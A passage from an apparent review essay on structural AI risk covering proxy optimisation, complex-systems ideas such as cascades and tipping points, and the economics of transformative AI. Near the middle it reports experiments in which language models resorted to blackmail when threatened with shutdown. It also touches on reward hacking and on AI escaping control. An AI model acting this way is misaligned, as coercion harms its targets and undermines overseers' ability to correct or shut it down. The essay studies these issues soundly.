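| Same proxy, with diversity and well-being held fixed | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5 | 7 | 19.2 |
| Same proxy, if revenue can't exceed well-being | 4.1 | 8.2 | 0 | 4.1 | 16.3 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The proxy rises from 6 to 14.1 while the total falls from 18 to 14.1. This happens because, as long as well-being is above its minimum, the robot can give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum.

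Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy will push the person's total value below any chosen level. The first is that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, as it grows. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, attributes can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1. When both conditions hold, a cleverer robot doesn't help, because the theorem covers every method of optimisation.

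The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy or switches the robot off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what happens when those assumptions change. If the robot must leave diversity and well-being as they are, the total rises to 19.2. The designers can do better by building the proxy from two attributes, the ones where extra resources would currently add the most and the least value. At the start these are revenue and well-being, and one more unit of resources adds about seven times as much value when spent on revenue. If the robot maximises their sum and holds the other attributes fixed, it trades well-being for revenue until both equal 5, which is the best possible state. In general this takes many rounds, and the designers must choose a new proxy for each one. The difficulty is that the robot has to avoid disturbing things that nobody has managed to list.

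### Reading the features as people's interests

At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the theorem without changing the mathematics, letting each attribute stand for a different person's interest. If the designers leave one person's interest out of the objective, the system takes resources from her to serve the others, until she is worse off than before. Valenzuela and Harding conclude that a foundational argument of technical AI safety supports bringing under-represented viewpoints into the field.

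Some members of the audience doubted that the theorem would apply to real systems if the attributes were not independent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't require the attributes to be statistically independent, but they do assume that the robot can lower any one of them without making the others harder to achieve. Suppose instead that revenue can never exceed well-being, because unhappy users leave. The robot then has to protect well-being, which ends at 4.1, even though well-being isn't part of its objective. Diversity still falls to zero. Interests often overlap in this way, as when a city cleans its air to attract tourists and its residents benefit too. The people most at risk are those whose welfare doesn't benefit anyone the system serves.

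This change of reading also removes the designer's motive to include the missing attributes. In the original version, she regrets the outcome because the attributes she left out were her own. If they belong to somebody else, she may welcome the outcome. In the table, the people whose interests are revenue and engagement each have 7.1 under the bad proxy and only 5 in the best state, so they lose by including the other two. The theorem predicts that the powerful will harm people they leave out, but it takes a moral or political argument to show why the powerful should mind.

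Even calling the last row "best" requires such an argument, because it assumes that a point counts the same whoever receives it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) had already drawn on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to argue that society must judge collectively which values to pursue, and that some misalignment with somebody's values is therefore inevitable.

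Including a group's interests in an objective is also different from including its members in a research community. A company could measure a group's welfare without hiring any of its members, or hire them without changing the objective. There is some evidence on a third option, asking the public. Valenzuela and Harding describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. The public's rules differed considerably from the developer's. A model trained on them performed as well as one trained on the developer's rules and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. But audience members worried that keeping only rules with wide support would favour majority views and so cause the exclusion that Hadfield-Menell warns about.

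### The charge of rediscovery

If AI safety researchers keep reaching conclusions that social scientists reached decades ago, they have another reason to start from social scientists' work. The management scholar Steven Kerr described the proxy problem in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975), with examples such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. A harsher charge is that AI safety researchers take such ideas without credit. The table compares several works with older ones they resemble.

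| Older work | AI safety work | Does it give credit? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr (1975) | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Yes | Conditions under which any incomplete objective ends badly |
| Holmström and Milgrom (1991), on jobs with several tasks | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | No | A result that holds for every method of optimisation |
| Incomplete-contract theory, from the 1970s on | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | Yes, at length | A proposal that AI learn a community's norms |
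| Goodhart's law (1975) | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Yes, to economics | A place for the law among other causes of reward hacking |
| Rentier-state theory (Beblawi and Luciani, 1987) | Kulveit and colleagues | Yes | AI profits in the role of oil, and links to the economy and culture |
| Winner (1980), on the politics of technology | Kulveit and colleagues | Not in their section on culture | An account of how AI could replace people in spreading ideas |
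| Winner (1980) | Curtis and colleagues | Yes | Research proposals for AI safety |

The harsher charge mostly fails. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, one of whom is a professor of law and economics, present their whole paper as lessons from those two fields. Nobody can write every contingency into a contract, so law and custom fill the gaps. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday doesn't mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, and a removal worker knows to walk around a vase even if her contract only mentions boxes. They conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need similar help from outside the reward function, so AI systems will have to read and predict what a community would condemn. They treat this as a different research programme from learning individuals' preferences, since norms belong to groups. Their paper is probably the most thorough attempt in the table to build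 alignment on social science.

The clearest omission is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper, the closest economic precursor of the proxy theorem. They showed that when employers pay for the part of a job they can measure, workers put less effort into the rest, so a fixed wage is sometimes better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't cite the paper, although Hadfield-Menell knew of it, having cited it three years earlier.

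Langdon Winner's case is less clear. He argued that technologies can embody particular arrangements of power and that some practically require them. Kulveit and colleagues share his interest in how a technology can rearrange power without anyone intending it, but they draw on different parts of the social sciences. They credit evolutionary anthropologists and historians of media in their section on culture, and rely on the social scientists Charles Tilly and Margaret Levi in their account of the state. Seven comparisons are also too few to show what the field usually does, especially since several involve the same people.

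Researchers can give less credit to an idea's source as the idea becomes familiar. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) attributes Goodhart's law to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes it to Goodhart in 1984. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) introduces the gap between a proxy and its purpose as "a classic problem in AI safety" before naming the law.

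Papers can also cite older work without understanding it. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, cites research on rentier states but describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries. Much of rentier-state theory is about how rulers use oil money to keep citizens content without giving them a say. That danger is different from poverty and arguably closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A political scientist would probably have caught the mistake.

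Dobbe objects to this kind of neglect rather than to missing citations. He wrote in 2022 that the lessons of system safety "have yet to be absorbed" in research on AI systems and in policy proposals. Jedlička similarly charges that Kulveit and colleagues use social science superficially.

On the other side, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) defend the value of stating Goodhart's law mathematically in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They trace the law from Goodhart's remark about monetary policy to the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997, and note that it long lacked a formal statement. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) likewise credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with "formalising the intuition" behind the proxy problem.

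Majka and El-Mhamdi use mathematics to separate harmless targets from disastrous ones, whereas Goodhart's law, as usually stated, applies to every target. They treat a proxy as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal when someone selects only outcomes with very high proxy scores. Suppose the goal and the error follow bell curves, are unrelated, and the goal's variance is four times the error's. Among outcomes that score above some very high number, the average value of the goal is then about 80 per cent of that number. The goal keeps improving as that number rises, even though the proxy gets worse at telling one high-scoring outcome from another. They call this the benign case. In another case, extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal and tend to occur when the goal is low. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal towards zero.

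Deriving an old conclusion independently can also be useful. The problem Kerr described also arises with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which is neither lazy nor greedy. So the problem doesn't require the human laziness or greed that a reader of Kerr's examples might blame.

Some participants at Stanford worried, however, that formalising a concept can fix its meaning before anyone has understood it. They gave the example of intersectionality, the idea that forms of disadvantage can combine into something different from their sum. A fairness test that checks a triage model's errors by race and then separately by sex could pass the model even if it makes more errors for Black women than for other patients.

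## What complex systems science contributes

The most useful ideas from complex systems science for studying structural risk from AI are feedback, cascades, emergence and tipping points. Scientists have measured some of these in real systems, but writers on AI often use them only as metaphors.

### Feedback and cascades

Feedback occurs when a system's output affects its later input. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Sellers look at the prediction before they set a price, and the algorithm later learns from the sale, so an error in one prediction could lead to errors in later ones.

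Whether a feedback loop makes an error grow depends on how strongly each step affects the next. In a 2022 study cited by Kolt and colleagues, Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu examined the property website Zillow's estimates for American homes. They found a feedback loop, but each step passed on only part of a change. If an estimate that is $10,000 too high raises the next one by $5,000, and that raises the one after by $2,500, the error fades. Disturbances died out in their simulations, and so did the real one that followed the declaration of a pandemic emergency in March 2020.

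The same arithmetic describes a cascade, in which one failure causes others. If each failure triggers R more on average, one initial failure leads to an average of R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

| R | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure triggers nothing |
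|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

The last column assumes a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 failures to the expected total, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 90. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit, and a cascade may continue until little is left to fail. People who judge a system by its past incidents could easily miss the danger, because even at 0.99 more than a third of initial failures cause no further failures.

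Kolt and colleagues describe power cuts that shut down internet connections and so cause more power cuts. They expect similar links if AI controls infrastructure such as the water supply that cools the data centres it runs on. Financial markets have already had a cascade among automated systems. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's sales so fast that the main American share index was briefly down about 9 per cent. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, cite this "flash crash" as a case in which speed and tight connections turned efficiency into instability. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Sornette and colleagues want comparable delays for AI-driven decisions with large or irreversible consequences.

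Epidemiologists can estimate R for a disease by tracing infections. There is no established estimate of R for failures of AI systems in hospitals, banks or power grids, so regulators can use the formula to decide what to measure but not to judge how close these systems are to widespread failure.

### Many copies of one model

A shared model can make many organisations fail at once without any cascade, as with the twenty hospitals that buy the same triage model. Sharing also changes what people learn from experience. If each hospital has its own model, with a one in twenty chance of a serious fault in any year, at least one hospital has a fault in 64 per cent of years, so the others get practice at taking its patients. If they all share one model with the same chance of a fault, 95 per cent of years pass without a fault anywhere, and managers may decide that they don't need spare beds.

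Suppose these hospitals belong to a much larger health system in which R is 0.9. Whether the twenty hospitals use independent models or a shared one, they have one initial fault a year on average, which leads to about 10 failures in all. With independent models, these failures are scattered over the years, whereas the shared model causes about 200 failures once every twenty years. Barriers that stopped all spread between hospitals would reduce the 200 failures only to 20, because all twenty hospitals use the same flawed model.

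Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May made a similar point about finance in "Systemic risk in banking ecosystems" (2011). A bank can reduce its own risk by spreading its money over many kinds of investment. But if every bank spreads its money in the same way, the same losses hit them all at once. Haldane and May wanted regulators to consider the diversity of the whole system as well as the safety of each bank.

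Fairness researchers have also studied this problem. In "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan borrowed the farming term for growing a single crop. They modelled firms that rank the same job applicants, and proved that the firms can make worse hires overall if they all adopt one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own method. If the shared algorithm misjudges a good applicant, every firm misjudges her, whereas a firm using its own method might have noticed her.

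Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject about 1 qualified applicant in 3,000, but if they all use the same model, they all reject 1 in 5. Rishi Bommasani and co-authors (2022) found in experiments that training models on the same data reliably made such repeated rejection more common. Connor Toups and co-authors (2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that some users got wrong results from every system available.

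Haldane and May ask whether the system survives, while fairness researchers ask who is shut out everywhere. The two groups could use much of the same data, such as records of which organisations depend on which models. Both would also have to consider the benefits of sharing models, since Kolt and colleagues point out that reusing an expensive model is efficient. If the savings paid for enough testing to cut the shared triage model's yearly chance of a fault to 1 in 200, the hospitals would have a tenth as many faults on average. They might reasonably prefer the shared model, unless a simultaneous failure would be intolerable.

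### Emergence and tipping points

A system shows emergence when people can describe and predict its overall patterns without following every part. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it will flow through a pipe, without tracking individual molecules. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want AI researchers to use roughly this definition. David Krakauer is president of the Santa Fe Institute, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is a professor there.

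AI researchers more often mean an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. In one well-known example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Kolt and colleagues compare such jumps to water freezing at a certain temperature. A speaker in the panel discussion *Complex systems science in the AI era* calls the jumps the "best example" of laws common to complex systems.

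Water reorganises when it freezes, but Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump in a test score doesn't show that anything has reorganised inside the network. The jump may also come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-step task only if every step is right. As its success rate on each step improves from 60 to 80 to 95 per cent, its score goes from under 1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Scoring each step separately would have shown fairly steady progress.

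Krakauer and colleagues find other evidence more persuasive. In unpublished work on a type of image-recognition network, Guth and Ménard found that as the network grew, its error on new data peaked and then fell, and that the structure of what it had learned changed at that peak. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability, but they find the evidence for most such claims about language models incomplete.

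A sudden jump in capability can matter for safety whatever physicists call it, since a program that completes a cyberattack is far more dangerous than one that always fails at the last step. The dispute matters mainly for prediction, because people who test models may be able to foresee a jump if it results from steady progress on single steps.

A tipping point is a threshold at which a system changes abruptly, like the one in Kasirzadeh's account of collapse. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 how crowds can have one, and his model works equally well for companies. Suppose 100 firms are deciding whether to let AI replace their managers. The first will do it regardless, the second once one competitor has, the third once two have, and so on, so all 100 replace their managers. If the second firm instead waits for two competitors, the first firm acts and nobody follows, although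 the firms' average willingness has barely changed. If the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe works like this, researchers could learn little about the outcome from a survey of managers' average attitudes.

Some tipping points can be detected in advance, because a system near its threshold tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances. Stephen Carpenter and other ecologists tested this by gradually adding predatory fish to a lake over three years. Statistical warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing. Sornette and colleagues want similar indicators to detect growing concentrations of power or a loss of resilience as AI spreads. These would be much harder to interpret, because there is no economy without AI to serve as a comparison, as a nearby unaltered lake did for the ecologists.

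### Borrowed vocabulary

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, complains that discussions of AI regulation mostly use complexity as "a rhetorical label". The complaint is fair, but his own proposal, to map feedback loops and simulate policies before adopting them, is also conceptual. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), he goes further and claims that university dropout and AI governance share a formal structure, relying on a table that lists feedback, path dependence and three other properties in both domains. The table doesn't let anyone deduce how a company will respond to a new rule from how students respond to a course requirement, as a formal correspondence would.

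Scenarios are more useful than labels. Darius and colleagues imagine AI agents trading on an electricity grid. The agents might destabilise the market by all buying or selling at once, or they might keep prices high without agreeing to. A grid operator could simulate both possibilities. Darius and colleagues describe research on such risks as just beginning, and their scenarios don't show how likely either outcome is.

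One way to distinguish a result from borrowed terminology is to ask what observation could have proved it wrong. The Zillow finding would have been wrong if the loop had magnified errors, and the lake finding would have been wrong if the lake had changed without warning. It is hard to think of an observation that would refute the claim that AI is a complex adaptive system.

### Regulation before the evidence is complete

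Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, draw three principles for regulation from complexity research. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, should revise rules as conditions change, and should set risk thresholds that allow action on incomplete evidence. For example, they might tighten safety standards after interim red-teaming results reveal a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final report.

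The argument for early action is that waiting can do more harm than restricting too soon. If a flaw affects 100 systems and the number doubles every week, it affects 1,600 after four weeks. Starting a restriction four weeks sooner may add only four weeks of inconvenience. Closing a border can therefore make sense at the start of a pandemic but very little sense later.

But a flaw that stays in the same 100 systems does not become sixteen times worse while regulators investigate. The harm from early restrictions can also grow, for instance if they keep new competitors out of a market. Kolt and colleagues accept that the case for precaution depends heavily on how closely AI systems are connected to other systems, and they leave its application to particular settings for future work. That work would require something like an estimate of R.

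Their second and third principles are also in some tension. They note that existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, do not specify what information would lead officials to change them, and they think this flexibility may be an advantage. But officials can't act on a threshold in time unless they have some idea beforehand of what would cross it.

### Doubts about catastrophe

Several prominent complexity researchers doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, though there is no good survey of how common this doubt is. In a public debate in Toronto in 2023, Mitchell argued that AI is not an existential threat. She has long found it implausible that a machine could be smart enough to outwit humanity but fail to understand what people meant by their instructions. AI safety researchers usually reply that a machine might understand what people meant and still pursue a different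 goal.

Krakauer and colleagues give another reason for thinking less of today's models, though they don't discuss catastrophe. They define intelligence as doing more with less, as when a physicist uses one law to explain gravity, sound and light. In their view, language models have many capabilities, as calculators do, but lack this kind of intelligence. They also expect many of those capabilities to exceed people's. Their argument therefore offers little reassurance about safety, since a system that breaks into a bank by brute force does as much damage as one that does it elegantly.

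Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. They object to thinking of the models as agents. A price summarises supply and demand but leaves out most of the detail, and a language model does something similar with text. Such summaries can mislead. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Large models are least accurate about cases rare in their training data, so they may make culture more uniform.

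Farrell and colleagues think talk of superintelligent agents distracts people from asking who will gain and who will lose. They point out that people had to fight for libel law and deposit insurance when print and banking spread. They concede that future systems may be more like agents. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on their work, argues that treating large models as "self-motivated agents in the making" is a category error.

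The contrast between an agent and a social technology weakens when a company puts a model inside software that plans and carries out long tasks. Social technologies can also be dangerous, as markets and bureaucracies have ruined many lives. Farrell and colleagues' comparison fits gradual disempowerment fairly well, since that scenario doesn't require a power-seeking AI.

Sornette and colleagues apply a similar argument to experiments in which language models resorted to blackmail when researchers gave them conflicting goals or threatened to shut them down. They call it a category error to see this as a sign of malign agency, as some observers did. A model learns from treaties, contracts and negotiations in which people with leverage often coerce others. Blackmail is a form of this coercion in which the blackmailer offers silence in exchange for compliance, and Sornette and colleagues expect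 a model to reproduce it when the situation resembles those in its training data.

This is a plausible account of where the behaviour comes from, but Sornette and colleagues don't test it. Researchers could do so by training a model on text with far fewer examples of coercion and repeating the experiments. Even if the account is right, blackmail harms its victim just as much when the model learned it from people, and Sornette and colleagues agree that concern about the behaviour is justified in practice. They doubt that moral training can reliably remove the behaviour, and would put more effort into controlling who uses AI, how fast it spreads and what incentives surround it.

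They still expect serious danger. They think more capable AI would speed up conflicts that societies have so far survived partly because institutions and technology moved slowly. They use long-term trends in population, economic growth and technology to predict a major reorganisation of society around 2050, give or take twenty years. The forecast is hard to test because it covers forty years and is not about a single event.

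Sornette and colleagues mainly reject the idea that the danger comes from a hostile machine, and Kolt and colleagues also take catastrophic failures seriously. Within AI safety, Dan Hendrycks devotes a chapter of his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) to complex systems. He warns that nobody can foresee every failure by analysing a system on paper, and that improving the parts one at a time may not make the whole safe. He has not dismissed the risk of extinction from AI, and he directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on that risk.

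## How mainstream economists came to study transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Economists already had models linking technology, wages and growth, so they could study the effects of very capable machines by changing a few assumptions in those models. Their conclusions differ widely. Some expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual productivity growth over the next decade, while others have written models in which growth has no upper limit.

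### From a speculative idea to a research programme

The idea of machines that improve themselves came from outside economics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines and cause an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". The economist Robin Hanson wrote about the economics of such an acceleration in 2008, but in a magazine for engineers.

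William Nordhaus put the idea into a mainstream growth model in a 2015 working paper, "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" He was already known for adding climate change to growth models, which later won him a Nobel prize. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which advances in computing make economic growth speed up sharply. Whether this happens in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative costs change. If the elasticity between computers and workers is above 1, firms keep switching to computers as they get cheaper, growth accelerates, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and had technology improve by 10 per cent a year.

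He then looked for early signs of a singularity in economic data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, lists six tests. If a singularity were approaching, for example, productivity growth should have been accelerating, but it was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not happen before 2100. Tests like these can show whether an acceleration has begun, but they are poor at ruling out a later one that depends on machines nobody has built yet.

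The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organisation that publishes many leading economists' working papers, held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that the resulting book dealt mostly with systems that do narrow tasks. But Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, told the conference that computers would eventually do almost everything people can, because the brain is a computer too.

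At the same conference, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones presented growth models that economists still use for this question. The models' results depend partly on how much easier new discoveries become as technology improves. Suppose that, with the number of human researchers unchanged, a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology raises the yearly amount of new technology by e per cent. In the table, technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 per cent a year.

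| e | Technology after 50 years | Growth rate by then | Technology after 90 years | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.3% | 3.6 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2% | 6.0 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4% | 100 | 20% |

With e at 1.5, the equation gives infinite technology after 100 years. Some resource would run out first, so the equation can't describe the whole century, but growth could become very fast before then. Cunningham and colleagues report that e has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more researchers. If AI could do research, better technology would in effect supply more researchers, which could push e above 1.

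Philip Trammell, then at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, surveyed these models in "Economic Growth under Transformative AI", a 2023 NBER working paper. They distinguished AI that replaces people in making goods from AI that replaces them in producing ideas. The first generally raises growth and lowers the share of income going to wages, and the second raises growth further.

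Charles Jones then added extinction to the calculation in "The AI Dilemma" (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent risk each year of killing everyone, and society can stop using it at any time and keep what it has gained. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, society should use AI for 40 years and accept roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the dollar is worth only a quarter as much, society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Jones assumes the yearly risk, so his model can't be used to judge whether 1 per cent is realistic, but it lets economists discuss extinction with the methods they use to decide how much to spend on road safety.

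*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) listed nine "Grand Challenges", including growth, income distribution, decision-making power and safety risks. In September 2025 the NBER held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford. Brynjolfsson asked contributors to "suspend disbelief", assume that such AI existed, and work out what it would mean for their specialties. The resulting volume of sixteen studies came out in September 2026.

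Two months earlier, the three editors had organised a public statement with Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement warned that AI might transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed but told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that it was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow. The signatures show that the subject has become respectable, but they are a poor guide to what economists expect, because one of the best-known sceptics also signed.

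### Acemoglu's small number

That sceptic is Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won a Nobel prize in 2024 for his work on institutions. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), he estimated that AI could do tasks making up about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years. That comes to 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI reduced labour costs by about 27 per cent. Labour is only a little over half of total costs, so the average saving is about 14.4 per cent. He then multiplied:

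0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, would therefore be about 0.66 per cent higher after ten years. Acemoglu reduced this to about 0.53 per cent because the experiments had mostly used easy tasks. Allowing for extra investment, he expected American GDP to be 1.1 to 1.6 per cent higher at the end of the decade, as Infobae's *Daron Acemoglu, economista turco y premio nobel, sobre la productividad* (2026) reports.

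The multiplication relies on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. If one activity becomes slightly cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the saving times that activity's share of the economy. The theorem holds for small changes, but the result depends on the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a middle estimate of about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. No single assumption has to be outlandish to produce such a gap, because doubling each of the share of tasks AI can do, the share worth automating and the saving on labour makes the result eight times larger.

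Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would speed up science, because he thought this was unlikely to matter much within ten years. He differs most from economists who study self-improving AI on this point. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and he doubts that anyone is near it.

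Acemoglu has revised his view of the technology more than his forecast. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim that the recent acceleration in AI had surprised him, and that AI could "definitely" do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years. He was describing what AI could do, which his original calculation already put at about 20 per cent of work, but Guggenheim presented it as a forecast that 10 per cent of jobs would be displaced. He still expects firms to automate only about 5 per cent. In an essay described by Inc. Russia, he calls that figure a rough guess and concedes that models have improved faster than he expected, but says the forecast is broadly holding because few applications are easy for firms to adopt. Even if firms did automate 10 per cent of tasks, the same saving per task would raise productivity by only about 1.4 per cent over the decade.

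The data so far fit his forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues, all at the Federal Reserve, find that AI's effect on American productivity growth appears to be small. But the data also fit forecasts of a slow start followed by very rapid growth.

### Bottlenecks and explosive growth

Acemoglu's formula is a poor guide to what happens when AI makes a large part of all work almost free. To study that, economists often use a model in which tasks need one another. Suppose a drug company needs both ideas for drugs and clinical trials. If the two tasks have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is

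Y = 2 / (1/ideas + 1/trials)

With both inputs at 1, output is 1. If AI makes ideas ten times as plentiful, output rises to 1.82, and with a hundred times as many ideas, to 1.98. Even unlimited ideas only double output, because the company still has to run the trials. If the people who used to think of ideas ran trials instead, doubling the number of trials, output would still be capped at 4.

In the NBER volume, Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to research. He argues that experiments, regulatory approval and adoption by people would slow innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. AI that can do many kinds of task would therefore help more than AI that is brilliant at a few.

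The limit depends on the elasticity and on how many tasks AI can do. The table shows the largest possible increase in output when AI makes the supply of some tasks unlimited and the supply of the others stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Half of tasks unlimited | 90% of tasks unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
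| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

An economist who believes in bottlenecks can therefore still forecast an enormous change. The model also implies that when ideas are ten times as plentiful and the elasticity is 0.5, about 91 per cent of income goes to the trials. If people still run the trials, their pay rises as AI improves, which is the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Their forecast depends on AI being able to do the remaining tasks too.

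Growth becomes explosive under stronger assumptions. Either machines must be able to do every essential task, including making more machines, or the elasticity must be high enough that no task is essential. Society must also reinvest much of the output in more machines, and nothing scarce, such as energy or the time an experiment takes, can limit production. If technology also keeps improving, growth keeps accelerating. If AI does the research as well and pushes e above 1, the equations give infinite output in finite time.

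In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) describes scenarios he developed with Donghyun Suh in which output grows more than tenfold within twenty years while wages collapse. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* discusses a more extreme forecast, in which the economy grows by 50 per cent in 2032, and points out that the forecast's modelling choices remove most of the frictions found in real economies.

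In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed a group that included 69 leading economists and 52 AI experts. Most of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. Better forecasts of AI progress alone would therefore leave much of the disagreement in place, so economists also need evidence about bottlenecks.

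### Measuring recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues try to supply some of that evidence for AI research itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without more human researchers, more computing power or other outside inputs. In their model this happens if

r × p × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, so r is 1. The response of AI capabilities to better algorithms, c, is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The remaining number, p, is the gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

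To estimate p, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Reaching 15 per cent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

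This calculation is useful but sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current value. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent gain would be nearly 19 per cent per point.

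The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort is still tripling, that would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. Two of the same researchers accordingly call the calibration "very loose" in a later note (METR 2026) and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

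Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be temporary or narrow. If training an AI system involves two necessary processes and AI speeds up only one, the total cost approaches the cost of the other, just as the drug company's output approaches a limit set by its trials. The acceleration then ends unless AI comes to speed up both processes. AI could also become much better at writing efficient code without becoming much better at running a factory. In that case AI research would speed up, but the rest of the economy might barely change.

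### Why economists engaged

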